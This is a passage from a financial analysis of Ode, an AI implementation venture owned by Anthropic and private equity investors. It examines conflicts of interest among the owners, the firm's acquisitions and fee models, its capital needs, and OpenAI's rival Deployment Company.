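The timing fits. Anthropic first filed confidentially for the listing on 1 June, according to National Law Review, four weeks after announcing the venture. So it was probably preparing its accounts for investors while it negotiated the deal. According to Mint, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 but a small operating profit in the second quarter. Adding a new business with high costs and few customers would have made it harder to stay profitable.

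A services business would also make Anthropic look less efficient, because a consulting firm usually needs more consultants to do more work, while AI companies can sell more use of a model without hiring in proportion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months at $6.6 million per employee, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff and $35 billion in revenue, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

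If Anthropic had employed Ode's 100 engineers itself, and each brought in $400,000 a year, its revenue per employee would have fallen by less than 2%, to about $6.5 million. With 1,000 such engineers, it would have fallen by about 15%, to $5.6 million. The effect would have been minor in 2026 but could become significant if Ode grows as its owners hope.

Accounting was therefore probably a secondary benefit. Ode was too small in 2026 to hurt Anthropic's results much, and investors already had to interpret a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, most of it from changes in the value of financial instruments. The case for separation is stronger over several years, since a services company with thousands of employees would need different management and might attract different shareholders.

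### What Anthropic gave up

Sharing ownership means that about 80% of any profit from Ode will go to others. Inc. Russia reports that Taylor told TechCrunch Ode might one day be worth $1 trillion. That is an ambition rather than a forecast, but at that value the outside investors' implied stakes would be worth about $800 billion.

Anthropic can benefit without owning most of Ode, because it also sells Claude. Suppose a client pays Ode $10 million for a project, and Ode spends $2 million of that on Claude and makes a $1 million profit. Anthropic's share of the profit is $200,000, the same as Blackstone's, but Anthropic also gets $2 million in sales. If the client keeps using the system, it may buy more Claude every year after Ode's engineers have left.

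This makes a minority stake more attractive to Anthropic than it would be to an investor with nothing to sell. It also leaves Anthropic dependent on decisions it does not control. Ode's policy is to use Claude first and Anthropic's products where possible, but its engineers can choose a competitor's model when a project calls for it.

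## Investors with interests on more than one side

Outside investors reportedly committed about $1.2 billion to the venture, but probably little of that was their own money. A loss on Ode would therefore fall largely on their clients, such as pension funds and wealthy families, who did not pick the investment themselves. Some of those clients also own the companies that Ode hopes to serve.

### Whose money is at risk

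Goldman Sachs has come closest to saying whose money it invested. Nachmann called the venture an opportunity for Goldman's clients. According to the joint release from Anthropic and its partners, clients can invest in Goldman's alternatives through its own strategies, partnerships tailored to them or "open-architecture programs", and any of these could hold the stake.

Goldman Sachs' *Anthropic Raises $13B Series F at $183B Post-money Valuation* (2025) lists the growth equity team within Goldman's alternatives arm among the investors in Anthropic's September 2025 round. That team may also have invested in the venture, but Anthropic and its partners named only the bank, not a specific team.

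Blackstone has not named a fund either. Its chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, told shareholders in July that the venture was one of four AI-related companies and platforms Blackstone had created that quarter, according to Blackstone's call transcript (2026). He said the firm's position in AI gave "our investors" access to opportunities, which again suggests that the money came from clients. Blackstone separately bought shares in Anthropic itself through "funds affiliated with Blackstone", according to its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026).

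Blackstone may manage the stake through BXN1, a unit it created in April to invest in AI and other fast-growing technology. Garcia (2026) reported in *Blackstone Adds New Unit to Focus Its AI Momentum* that BXN1 would oversee AI investments from several pools of money, including private equity funds designed for individuals. One such fund, BXPE, had more than $25 billion of net assets in mid-2026, so a $300 million stake would have been about 1% of it. BXPE invested more than $2.5 billion in the quarter when the venture began. Private Equity Wire's *Anthropic drives record monthly gain for Blackstone private wealth fund* names only Anthropic and the payments company Stripe as purchases, but a stake of this size could easily go unmentioned.

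Hellman & Friedman, Leonard Green and Sequoia invest mostly through funds, so their limited partners probably bear most of the risk. General Atlantic's capital comes largely from wealthy families. Apollo could have invested through a client fund or with money from its insurance business. A client fund seems more likely, because an insurer owes its policyholders fixed payments and a new services company may pay no dividends for years.

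GIC invests Singapore's reserves and almost certainly used them for its stake. The other seven outside investors have not disclosed which fund or account holds their stake, or how much, if anything, each firm added from its own balance sheet. Anthropic's $300 million is company money, so its shareholders bear that risk, including anyone who has bought shares since the November listing.

### Owning the seller and the buyers

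The same managers control many of Ode's potential customers. In a May statement, Nachmann called the venture an opportunity for clients and said it could help the "expansive network of portfolio companies in our Asset Management business". Patrick Healy, chief executive of Hellman & Friedman, said it had substantial near-term value for his firm's companies.

Rodney Zemmel, who leads the Blackstone team that tries to increase the value of the firm's portfolio companies, announced Ode's launch on LinkedIn, according to the website The State of AI. Those companies are likely customers for Ode, and their chief executives might find it hard to treat his promotion of it as an ordinary supplier's pitch. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry* that owners were already pressing their companies to use AI in planning and reporting.

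In a hypothetical case, a manager runs a buyout fund that owns all of a manufacturer and a technology fund that owns 20% of the venture. The manufacturer pays the venture $10 million to automate its order processing. The work costs the venture $8 million, so the technology fund's share of the $2 million profit is $400,000.

If the project works, it adds $4 million a year to the manufacturer's profit. A buyer who pays ten times annual profit would pay $40 million more for the company. After the $10 million fee, the buyout fund would be $30 million better off. The table compares this result with a failed project and with two other prices. It leaves out tax and any savings before the sale.

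| Outcome | Buyout fund, which owns the client | Technology fund, which owns 20% of the venture | Both funds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work succeeds, price $10 million | Gains $30 million | Gains $0.4 million | Gains $30.4 million |
| Work fails, price $10 million | Loses $10 million | Gains $0.4 million | Loses $9.6 million |
| Work succeeds, price $12 million | Gains $28 million | Gains $0.8 million | Gains $28.8 million |
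| Work succeeds, price $8 million | Gains $32 million | Gains nothing | Gains $32 million |

The manager and the client both benefit if the work succeeds. A successful project is worth 75 times as much to the buyout fund as to the technology fund, so the manager has a strong reason to turn Ode away if it cannot help the company.

The limited partners' interests conflict over the price. Raising it from $10 million to $12 million costs the buyout fund $2 million, of which the technology fund receives $400,000 and the venture's other owners receive $1.6 million. If one fund held both stakes, its limited partners would lose $1.6 million overall, and the manager would have an obvious reason to object. If the stakes are in different funds, a pension fund that invested only in the buyout fund bears its share of the full $2 million loss, while a wealthy individual in the technology fund gains from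 the same overcharge.

The manager normally loses too. If it earns 20% of the profit in both funds, the higher price reduces its carried interest by $400,000 in the buyout fund and adds $80,000 in the technology fund. But a manager earns no carried interest from a fund that misses its minimum return. If the buyout fund would miss that return even at the lower price, the manager loses no carried interest there and still gains the $80,000. The conflict is therefore most dangerous for limited partners whose fund is already performing poorly.

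An upcoming sale of Ode could also change the calculation. If a buyer values Ode at 20 times its annual profit and assumes the extra $2 million will recur every year, the overcharge adds $40 million to Ode's price. The technology fund's share of that is $8 million, four times what the buyout fund lost. A careful buyer would ask how much of Ode's revenue comes from companies its own shareholders control, and what prices those companies pay.

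If no sale is expected, a manager in this position has more reason to want a low price. Cutting the price to $8 million saves the buyout fund $2 million and costs the technology fund only $400,000. Ode's other owners bear the remaining $1.6 million. Sequoia and GIC would have the most reason to complain, since they control fewer companies that could get a similar discount. Anthropic would also lose some profit, though it would still be paid for the client's use of Claude.

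Early access to Ode's engineers could be worth more than a discount. Ode had about 100 engineers in July, and its investors' networks include hundreds of companies. If a Blackstone company gets a team six months before an independent hospital group does, Blackstone's fund benefits even if both pay the same price. Ode's owners have not said how it decides which customers to serve first.

The example assumes a fixed fee, but fixed fees may not last. In November The Information reported that private equity firms and AI companies were still working out how to charge clients, and that Ode was pushing for payment based on results. If the manufacturer owed the $10 million only for a successful project, a failure would cost the buyout fund nothing. The venture would lose the $8 million it had spent, and the technology fund would bear $1.6 million of that. Payment by results protects the client's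 owners from failure, but someone has to decide how much of any rise in profit Ode caused, and a manager with an interest on both sides is a poor judge of that.

### The usual safeguards

Disclosure is one standard way for private funds to handle conflicts like these. US law treats investment advisers as fiduciaries, so they have to put clients' interests first and disclose conflicts fully enough for clients to consent. Much of this happens in the documents that limited partners sign when they join a fund. These documents often warn in general terms that the fund's companies may buy services from businesses in which the manager has an interest. A pension fund that joined years before Ode existed may therefore have already agreed to an arrangement like Ode's.

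Another is arm's-length pricing, which means charging what unrelated parties would have agreed to. A portfolio company can invite competing bids or compare its quote with what the supplier charges independent customers. Ode is supposed to serve independent companies too, so such prices should exist. But Ode builds custom systems, and it is hard to judge whether $10 million is a fair price for something nobody has built before, so a competing bid is the better test.

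Many funds also have an advisory committee of representatives from the larger limited partners. The manager brings serious conflicts to the committee, which can approve or object to a transaction. This works less well when the conflict involves two funds, because the buyout fund's committee looks after only that fund's investors. Its members may also hesitate to oppose a manager whose next fund they want to join.

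One common protection would probably not cover this conflict. Many managers must credit limited partners with some or all of the fees the managers collect from portfolio companies, usually by reducing the annual management fee. Ode's profit belongs to its shareholders, so a fund's share of it is an investment gain, not a fee to the manager.

Ode's investors have not disclosed whether they use any of these safeguards for its contracts. Anthropic and its partners did not mention conflicts in May, and neither did Hellman & Friedman and its partners in July. The managers very likely have general policies on conflicts, since large firms often own companies that could trade with each other. Outsiders cannot tell whether those policies require competing bids or a committee's approval before a portfolio company hires Ode.

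### Goldman Sachs as investor, manager and underwriter

Goldman has the most complicated position of the eight. It invested in the venture, apparently for clients, and owns companies that may hire Ode. It was also a lead underwriter of Anthropic's stock market listing in November. An underwriter helps a company prepare its prospectus and set a price, then sells the new shares to investors.

Goldman had the more prestigious of the two top roles. The Business Times' *In Anthropic’s IPO, Goldman and Morgan Stanley slug it out* lists the bank as "lead left", a title that refers to its place on the prospectus cover. Morgan Stanley was responsible for keeping the first day's trading orderly. According to Business Standard's *Wall Street banks set for banner year*, the 22 underwriters were due to share about $550 million, with Goldman and Morgan Stanley each getting roughly 20.5%. That is about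 $113 million each.

Goldman keeps the underwriting fee from the listing, while its clients probably take most of the gain or loss on Ode. If Goldman earns 20% of its clients' profit on the venture, their $150 million stake would have to grow almost fivefold, for a profit of about $565 million, before Goldman's share matched the fee. Goldman earned the fee within seven months of the venture's announcement and did not have to risk the $150 million to get it.

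Goldman's interests may conflict with those of its investment clients. A bank that wants to manage a company's large listing has a reason to please that company, for example by investing in its new venture. If Goldman had accepted poor terms on the venture for this reason, its clients would have borne the cost while the bank collected the listing fee.

Goldman was named as a founding partner on 4 May, and by early June Anthropic had chosen it and Morgan Stanley to lead the listing, according to The Next Web. That timing makes it reasonable to ask whether the investment helped Goldman win the role, but other evidence suggests it made little difference. Morgan Stanley, which is not among the venture's named investors, received the same share of the fees. The two banks had also led SpaceX's record listing in June, with Goldman in the same lead-left position. Anthropic may simply have hired the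 two banks with the most relevant experience.

Goldman's roles could still conflict after the listing. As a shareholder in Ode, it should want Ode to pay Anthropic as little as possible for Claude. As a bank, it presumably wants to work on Anthropic's future share sales and borrowing. Banks usually separate these businesses with information barriers, which stop investment staff from seeing what the bankers know. These barriers limit the misuse of confidential information, but the bank still has an interest in keeping a large client happy.

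US rules on underwriters' conflicts are of limited help because they focus on a bank's ties to the company selling shares, which in November was Anthropic, not Ode. Goldman has not said publicly how it manages its roles in the venture.

### The bar on backing both ventures

OpenAI was recruiting investors for its own venture, the Deployment Company, at the same time. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that shareholders in each venture were "said to be precluded" from investing in the other. It added that Goldman might still be in both, apparently because Anthropic and OpenAI each wanted the bank's help with a stock market listing.

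Axios was cautious on both points, and later announcements only partly resolve them. Goldman was still listed as an Ode investor in July, so if it did join OpenAI's venture, it had not lost its place in Anthropic's by then. Anthropic and its partners did not mention exclusivity in their May or July releases. Goldman's move from founding partner to ordinary consortium member may have been meant to make it look more neutral between the two AI companies, but it could have other explanations, such as a smaller role in running Ode.

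The reported bar covers investments in the two services ventures. It evidently does not stop a firm from owning shares in both AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, since Schwarzman said in April that Blackstone had invested in both. Axios did not report any limit on what portfolio companies could buy, so a Blackstone company may be free to hire the Deployment Company. It is also unclear whether the bar applies to an entire firm or only to the fund that invested, and how long it lasts.

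Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to want an exclusivity term. A large shareholder may learn what a venture charges and which of its projects fail, and either rival would value that information about the other. Exclusivity also gives an investment manager a financial reason to recommend one venture to the companies it invests in.

That second effect makes the managers' conflict worse. A manager that owns part of only one venture has a reason to steer its portfolio companies there, whereas one that owned 20% of both would earn about the same from either and could let each company choose the better supplier. According to Financial Express, Ode can use competitors' models when a project needs them. This reduces the harm to clients somewhat, but it does not help a client that would have been better off with OpenAI's engineers.

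Anthropic later sought a similar commitment from some senior bankers on its listing, asking them to restrict their work for rival AI companies, including OpenAI, for six months afterwards, according to The Korea Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). This was awkward for the banks because OpenAI was preparing its own listing with several of them, including Goldman. But the request applied to individual bankers, so a bank could assign a different team to OpenAI.

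### The managers' motives

Axios described the deals as "offensive and defensive" for private equity. The managers hoped for a very large return on the ventures, and they wanted ready access to AI expertise for the companies they already owned or might buy.

Part of the case for a large return is the size of the services market. Businesses spend about six dollars on services for every dollar on software, according to Lichtenberg. If AI lets a small team do the work of a large one, a new firm could win some of that spending at a much higher profit margin than a traditional consultancy. Axios compared the ambition to building a version of McKinsey, the management consulting firm, around AI from the start. Lichtenberg also cited Julien Bek, a Sequoia partner, who argued in April that the next great company would sell finished work, such as legal services or insurance processing, instead of software.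 That view may help explain why Sequoia invested.

Clients might need Ode for years, and that repeat business would strengthen the case. Anthropic and its partners argued in May that companies need to keep updating their AI systems because the underlying models improve every few weeks or months.

Better models could also reduce demand for Ode's services. Claude may eventually do much of the engineering that Ode now sells, and a hospital group could then manage with two or three technical staff of its own. Thoma Bravo stayed out of both ventures because Orlando Bravo doubted their long-run profits, and that concern applies here. If Ode can only grow by hiring, investors will probably value it more like a consulting firm than a software company.

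The defensive case depends less on Ode becoming a very large company. Hellman & Friedman manages about $115 billion, so if AI made its holdings 1% more valuable, the gain would be $1.15 billion, almost four times its reported commitment to the venture. A tenfold return on Ode would earn its funds $2.7 billion, as much as a rise of about 2.3% in the value of everything it manages. For Blackstone, which is much larger, the equivalent rise is only 0.2%.

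Portfolio companies that neglect AI may also sell for less. Lichtenberg reported that 85% of buyers consider a company's AI-enabled finance capabilities when valuing it. A fund preparing to sell therefore has a reason to pay for this work even if the savings arrive after the sale.

However, a manager can get much of this benefit without owning a stake in Ode, because its portfolio companies can deal with Anthropic directly or hire other engineering firms. A stake is most useful if it gives the manager earlier access to Ode's engineers, or knowledge from other clients' projects that it can use when considering its next purchase. The smaller investors may have no contractual right to either.

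A stake in Ode also gives private equity firms little protection against the damage that AI may do to the many software companies they own. Axios put the industry's software investments in the hundreds of billions of dollars and blamed AI developers for the fall in their value. Garcia reported that declines in some software holdings had already reduced Blackstone's private equity returns in the first quarter of 2026. Ode can help a manufacturer process orders, but it can do little for a software company whose customers no longer need its product. It might even make the problem worse, because a custom system built by Ode's engineers could replace software sold by a company that one of Ode's investors owns. If a manager had $10 billion in software companies and they lost 10% of their value, its $300 million stake in Ode would have to more than quadruple in value to make up the loss.

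## What the money has bought

On 21 May 2026, 17 days after its owners announced it, the venture made its first purchase. It bought Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm that built custom AI systems for other businesses, and gained an engineering team, clients and two future leaders.

### Fractional AI

Chris Taylor, Eddie Siegel and Travis May founded Fractional in 2024. They had worked together at the data company LiveRamp, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026). By November 2025, Fractional had served more than 30 clients and reported revenue at an annual rate of more than $12 million, according to a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer.

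The venture's two largest outside investors already knew Fractional's work. In the release announcing the purchase, Business Wire's *The AI-Native Enterprise Services Firm Backed by Anthropic*, Blackstone's Rodney Zemmel said Fractional had worked across his firm's portfolio, and Tarim Wasim, a partner at Hellman & Friedman, cited its success at his firm's companies. This probably made the purchase less risky than buying an unfamiliar company.

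The venture was the buyer, according to the release, although some headlines, such as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Makes First Acquisition for Enterprise AI Push*, name Anthropic. If the venture paid out of its investors' capital, outside investors bore about 80% of the cost.

The parties did not disclose the price or whether Fractional's owners took shares in the venture. Taylor and Siegel stayed to run the business, and buyers often pay founders partly in shares to encourage them to stay. If the venture valued Fractional at $120 million, ten times its run rate, and paid half in new shares at the venture's reported $1.5 billion valuation, the sellers would have received about 3.8% of the enlarged company. The original owners' stakes would have shrunk only slightly, with Anthropic's falling from 20% to about 19.2%.

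Fractional had also been a partner of OpenAI, and still described itself that way when it bought a smaller firm, Fabius, according to Pulse 2.0's *Fractional AI Acquires Fabius To Expand Applied AI Services*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the terms, that Fractional would end the 11-month partnership as part of the sale. The purchase gave the venture a team with experience of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI lost a partner that worked with companies owned by private equity firms.

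### The launch as Ode

When the venture took the name Ode with Anthropic on 15 July, Taylor and Siegel kept the jobs they had held at Fractional, as chief executive and chief technology officer.

More than half of Ode's roughly 100 engineers were former startup founders, according to *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026). Ode with Anthropic's job advert, *Staff Software Engineer*, asks for at least eight years in engineering and describes teams of two to five engineers and a product manager who build AI products for clients. At that size, 100 engineers could staff 20 to 50 projects at a time.

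A traditional consultancy can hire many graduates and train them on the job. Ode relies on senior engineers instead, which makes each team more capable but limits how quickly the company can grow, regardless of how much money its investors have promised.

### How far ownership shapes Ode's choices

Ode's Claude-first policy allows other models but still favours Anthropic. A mid-sized manufacturer that hires Ode probably lacks the staff to compare models itself, so it is likely to accept what Ode's engineers recommend. Those engineers work closely with Anthropic's applied AI team and know Claude best. Ode has not explained who decides when a competitor's model is the better choice.

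Clients own the software that Ode builds for them, which gives them some protection. A client unhappy with Claude's price or quality can pay someone to adapt the software to another model.

Most of Ode's clients keep the software and can even resell it without paying Ode a royalty, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a French summary of The Information's November report on Ode. AI agents wrote the summary and the site published it without human review, so its details deserve some caution. According to the summary, Anthropic's own engineers try to keep ownership of what they build and license it to the customer, and some companies have refused those terms. Ode therefore appears free to offer better ownership terms than Anthropic, its largest supplier.

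In May, SiliconANGLE wrote that Blackstone and the other investors expected their portfolio companies to be the first customers, with the wider market to follow. By November, Ode had several dozen clients, about half of them independent of the investors, according to Le Fil IA. Ode had expanded fairly quickly beyond the investors' portfolios, although the client count does not show how much revenue came from each half.

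Anthropic and Apollo also remain free to support firms that could compete with Ode, despite their stakes in it. On 19 May, two days before the Fractional purchase, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG became Anthropic's preferred partner for private equity, a market that overlaps heavily with Ode's. Millward (2026) points out in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* that Apollo's funds own Trace3, a technology services firm that also helps businesses adopt Claude.

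### Casper Studios

Ode announced its purchase of Casper Studios, another AI consultancy, on 20 August. Jay Singh, a former LinkedIn manager, co-founded Casper in 2022. The firm had about a dozen technical consultants, and its clients included Netflix, Pepsi and several hedge funds, according to The State of AI, which drew on Hornstein's report. Ode did not disclose the price, and Hornstein could not learn it.

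The two firms had already worked together for Sphera, a software company. Ode built a custom internal tool, and Casper automated work in customer support, consulting and project planning. Ode said the project cut bottlenecks from time-consuming tasks by 70%, but Millward does not describe how Ode measured this.

Casper does simpler work than Ode's original team. *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios* (Dina, 2026) describes Ode as building custom systems for the hardest problems. Casper instead sets up Anthropic's existing products, for example by connecting Claude to the software a client's staff already use. This work should be quicker and cheaper, so Ode could offer it to clients that cannot justify a project costing millions of dollars.

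It also ties Ode more closely to Anthropic. A custom system can run on a competitor's model, but a setup inside Anthropic's products is much harder to move. Taylor told The Information that Anthropic's tools could meet much of what businesses need. If he is right, Ode may need fewer engineers per client, and the policy of allowing competitors' models will matter less.

Casper's dozen consultants are a small addition for a company with $1.5 billion in backing. Even at $5 million per consultant, a very high price, Casper would have cost $60 million, or 4% of the total.

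### Fixed fees and payment for results

Most of Ode's clients pay a fixed fee. LogicGate, which sells risk and compliance software, paid a few million dollars for an AI agent that helps it set up new customers. The agent cut setup time from 120 days to 90 or fewer, according to Le Fil IA. LogicGate owns the agent and has begun selling it to other companies.

Because the fee is fixed, Ode earns nothing more from that contract even if LogicGate sells the agent to 500 companies. To earn more, Ode has to find another client and start another project. A software company would have kept the product and collected the income from those sales itself.

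Ode therefore wants more clients to pay bonuses when its work succeeds. Fewer than 10% did so in November, and Blackstone's companies all paid fixed fees. The bonuses usually depend on a particular division's EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). Ode and the client agree on the target after signing the contract, once an exploratory phase has given them enough data to set a starting point.

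The two sides can still disagree about how much of an improvement Ode caused. The payments company Stripe has warned software sellers that they may face such disputes unless the contract sets clear rules, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026). But OpenAI and the software company Salesforce have begun letting some customers pay by results, so Ode may have to do the same to compete.

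Payment by results also changes how much capital Ode needs. Engineers expect their wages every month, whether or not a client has paid.

Suppose an engineer costs $400,000 a year, which is plausible for San Francisco, though Ode's advert gives no salary. Anthropic advertised a similar job, *Applied AI Engineer, Startups*, at $280,000 to $320,000 before benefits and shares, and another engineering post at up to $405,000.

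A team of four engineers that spends six months on a project then costs $800,000 in wages. If the client pays a fixed fee of $2 million, half of it upfront, Ode has $1 million before it pays anyone, so the client is effectively financing the work.

Under a results-based contract, the client might instead pay $500,000 at the start and $2 million a year after launch if the division meets its target. Ode would have to find $300,000 to finish the project and wait 18 months from the start for the bonus. It would collect $2.5 million if the project succeeded, compared with $2 million under fixed fees, and lose the $300,000 if it failed. Three out of four projects would have to succeed for Ode to earn as much on average as from fixed fees.

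Shorter projects reduce this risk. Hyde, a competitor backed by Bain Capital Ventures and General Catalyst, ties nearly half of its contract revenue to results, according to Le Fil IA. But it sends only two engineers for about four weeks. At $400,000 a year each, their wages would come to around $60,000, so Hyde can afford many more failures than a firm that spends $800,000 on each project.

### What $1.5 billion is for

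The table applies the same assumptions to a company with 100 engineers, roughly Ode's size at launch, and to one with 1,000. In the last two rows, every client pays by results, each team starts a new project every six months, and the first bonuses arrive after 18 months. The figures cover wages only.

| | 100 engineers | 1,000 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for one year | $40 million | $400 million |
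| Time that $1.5 billion would cover wages with no income | 37.5 years | 3.75 years |
| Capital needed before the first bonuses, if clients pay $500,000 per project at the start | $22.5 million | $225 million |
| Capital needed before the first bonuses, if clients pay nothing at the start | $60 million | $600 million |

At its size in 2026, Ode could not spend $1.5 billion on wages in any reasonable period, and it may not need investors' money for wages at all. If it had 40 clients paying an average of $2 million a year, its revenue would be $80 million, twice the wages of 100 engineers. The client count and average fee are guesses, but they are consistent with several dozen clients and a fee of a few million dollars at LogicGate.

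Growth would use more of the money. If Ode grew steadily from 100 engineers to 1,000 over three years, it would pay about $660 million in wages. If fees covered only half of that, investors would have to supply the other $330 million, which would still leave more than $1.1 billion. Ode would need several hundred million dollars more to cover its work until clients paid if it charged all of them only for results, with nothing upfront, but it is far from doing so.

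Ode could spend the rest on acquisitions, but its two so far were of small firms. It would have to buy much larger consultancies, or many small ones, to spend most of its capital this way. Larger consultancies would bring more junior staff, which doesn't fit the small, senior teams Ode describes.

Some of Ode's managers also proposed using the money to invest in clients alongside the clients' owners, according to Le Fil IA, so that Ode would gain from any rise in a client's value. Thirty investments of $50 million each would have used the full $1.5 billion. Blackstone's teams rejected the idea and preferred bonuses. Their reasons are not public, but a likely one is that Blackstone's funds already own many of these companies and would have had to share the gains with Ode's other shareholders.

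The shortage of engineers also limits how fast Ode can use its capital. In October Anthropic announced a $100 million programme to train 10,000 engineers at its customers and partners by the end of 2027. That is only $10,000 per person, so the programme presumably teaches working engineers to use Claude rather than training beginners. It could give Ode more people to hire, but it could also help clients do the work without Ode.

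The $1.5 billion therefore looks too large for the company that existed in 2026. The investors most likely sized it for a company with a thousand or more engineers, with room for a large acquisition and for clients who pay late. They also took little risk by promising too much, because the money is reportedly in commitments and Ode may never ask for the last billion if it doesn't need it.

### A trillion-dollar company

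The trillion-dollar value that Taylor has suggested Ode might reach is about 670 times the $1.5 billion its investors committed.

Ode has not published its revenue. The closest public figure is Fractional's run rate of more than $12 million in November 2025, and a trillion dollars is about 83,000 times that. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Ode has gained engineers and clients since then, but a trillion dollars would still be 12,500 times the $80 million of revenue guessed above.

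Ode would need $100 billion in annual revenue to be worth $1 trillion, even if investors valued it at ten times its revenue, which would be generous for a consultancy. That revenue would be nearly three times the $35 billion that Anthropic reported for a 12-month period in its prospectus. At $800,000 of revenue per engineer, Ode would need 125,000 engineers, and their wages would be $50 billion a year.

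Taylor presumably does not expect to hire that many. Each engineer would then have to bring in far more revenue, either because Claude does most of the building or because clients pay Ode a share of large gains. Both are possible, but the first makes the second less likely. If Claude makes this work easy, other firms can do it too, and clients will have less reason to give Ode a share of their profits. Letting clients keep the software also prevents Ode from selling the same product many times, which is how technology companies usually grow faster than their staff.

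Ode would have to be worth $15 billion for its investors to earn a tenfold return, assuming they pay in the full $1.5 billion. If investors valued it at ten times its annual revenue, it would need $1.5 billion a year in sales, or about 1,900 engineers each bringing in $800,000. If they valued it at twice its revenue, as they might an ordinary consultancy, it would need more than 9,000 engineers.

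## OpenAI's Deployment Company, a rival deal on different terms

Ode's investors have no reported guarantee of a minimum return, so they make money only if Ode grows. OpenAI reportedly promised a minimum return to investors in its own services company, the OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo). News that OpenAI had raised money for DeployCo came out on 4 May, minutes before Anthropic announced its venture, according to Fiegerman and Singh in *OpenAI finalises $10 billion joint venture with PE firms to deploy AI*. OpenAI confirmed the deal a week later.

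The two companies do similar work. A typical Deployment Company project starts with a study of where AI would help the customer most, according to OpenAI (2026). Engineers then work inside the customer's organisation, connecting OpenAI's models to its data and software. The Deployment Company may have larger customers than Ode. Anthropic aimed its venture at mid-sized businesses, while two of OpenAI's main investors, Brookfield (2026) and TPG (2026), describe the Deployment Company as serving large enterprises.

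OpenAI also planned more ways to earn money from each project. A source told Vinn and Hu that the Deployment Company would charge for its engineers' work, take a share of revenue from products it develops, and own part of new ones. Ode lets most clients keep and resell what it builds. If clients agree to the Deployment Company's terms, it could earn much more than Ode from a product that sells widely.

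The Deployment Company grew faster than Ode at first, mainly by buying other firms. Its first purchase, the consulting and engineering firm Tomoro, brought about 150 engineers and other specialists. It then bought Northslope, which took it to several hundred engineers, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. It was still choosing its first customers at that point. By early August it was working with Conservice, a TPG-owned utility management company, to automate bill intake.

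### Investors and control

OpenAI said it had 19 partners but named only 15. TPG, an American private equity firm, leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. The other financial investors it named are B Capital, BBVA, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Goldman Sachs, SoftBank, Warburg Pincus and WCAS. Fiegerman and Singh also listed Dragoneer, which may be one of the four that OpenAI did not name.

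Goldman is the only firm that invested in both companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026). Axios had earlier reported that investors could not back both.

The other three named investors are consultancies: McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company, which is separate from Bain Capital. None of Ode's named investors is a consultancy. Axios's generous explanation was that the three would learn about OpenAI's plans and pass the knowledge on to clients. Its cynical one was that OpenAI had persuaded them to help pay for their own replacement. Both could be true. If AI is going to take some of their work anyway, a stake in the company taking it is a sensible hedge.

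Of the four lead investors, only Brookfield has published its contribution. It agreed to invest $500 million of the roughly $4 billion total. According to the March Reuters story that LexisNexis reprinted, TPG was due to commit the most, but TPG has not given a figure. It said three of its investment strategies, including its main buyout business, share the stake.

The investors put in $4 billion at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, so they own about 29% of a company valued at $14 billion. OpenAI presumably holds most of the other 71%, though some may be set aside for staff.

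OpenAI paid far less than the investors for its larger share. It planned to contribute $500 million at first, with an option to add $1 billion, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5bn to private-equity joint venture*. The $500 million was to be in OpenAI shares, which the Deployment Company could use to buy technology from other businesses.

Anthropic's partners reportedly valued their company by counting only what each side paid in. If OpenAI's investors had done the same, OpenAI would have received 11% of the new company and the investors 89%. Instead, the investors accepted that OpenAI's name, technology and staff were worth about $9.5 billion to the company.

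OpenAI says it majority-owns and controls the Deployment Company, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI would hold super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. Under the March plan, each of the four lead investors would get a board seat. OpenAI has not said whether they received the seats, and Brookfield described its own rights only as standard for a minority investor.

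OpenAI will therefore normally have to include all of the Deployment Company's revenue and costs in its own accounts. Anthropic can probably report its share of Ode's result on a single line. If OpenAI wanted to keep the cost of hiring engineers out of its results before a stock market listing, this structure was the wrong choice. It could still report the business as a separate segment, which some of Vinn and Hu's sources saw as an advantage in itself.

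### The guaranteed return

Reporters describe four main protections and limits for the Deployment Company's investors:

- They hold preferred equity, so they are ahead of OpenAI in the queue for the company's money.
- They have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%.
- They can leave after five years.
- Their gains stop at a cap.

OpenAI mentioned none of these in its announcement. TPG declined to comment on the guarantee, according to Private Equity Wire's *TPG frames OpenAI partnership as standard operating model for PE firm*.

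Brookfield has been much more open. Its listed private equity company, Brookfield Business Corporation, leads its investment and has to answer analysts' questions every quarter. On a call in May, the company's chief executive, Anuj Ranjan, said the investment was a preferred instrument with a minimum return "in the high teens" (Brookfield Business Corporation, 2026, call transcript). In July, the company's results statement confirmed that the deal had closed and described the stake as preferred equity with a contracted return (Brookfield Business Corporation, 2026). The final terms therefore included the guarantee for Brookfield, though smaller investors may have a different deal.

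There is less evidence for the cap. Axios reported it twice but could not find out its level. Ranjan told analysts that Brookfield could still have "pretty dramatic upside", which suggests that any cap for Brookfield is well above the guaranteed minimum.

News reports also differ on whether the 17.5% is an annual or a total return. The Financial Times called it an annual return, though Reuters, summarising that story, said it could not immediately verify the report. Axios wrote in May that investors could exit after five years "with a 17.5% gain", which sounds like a total.

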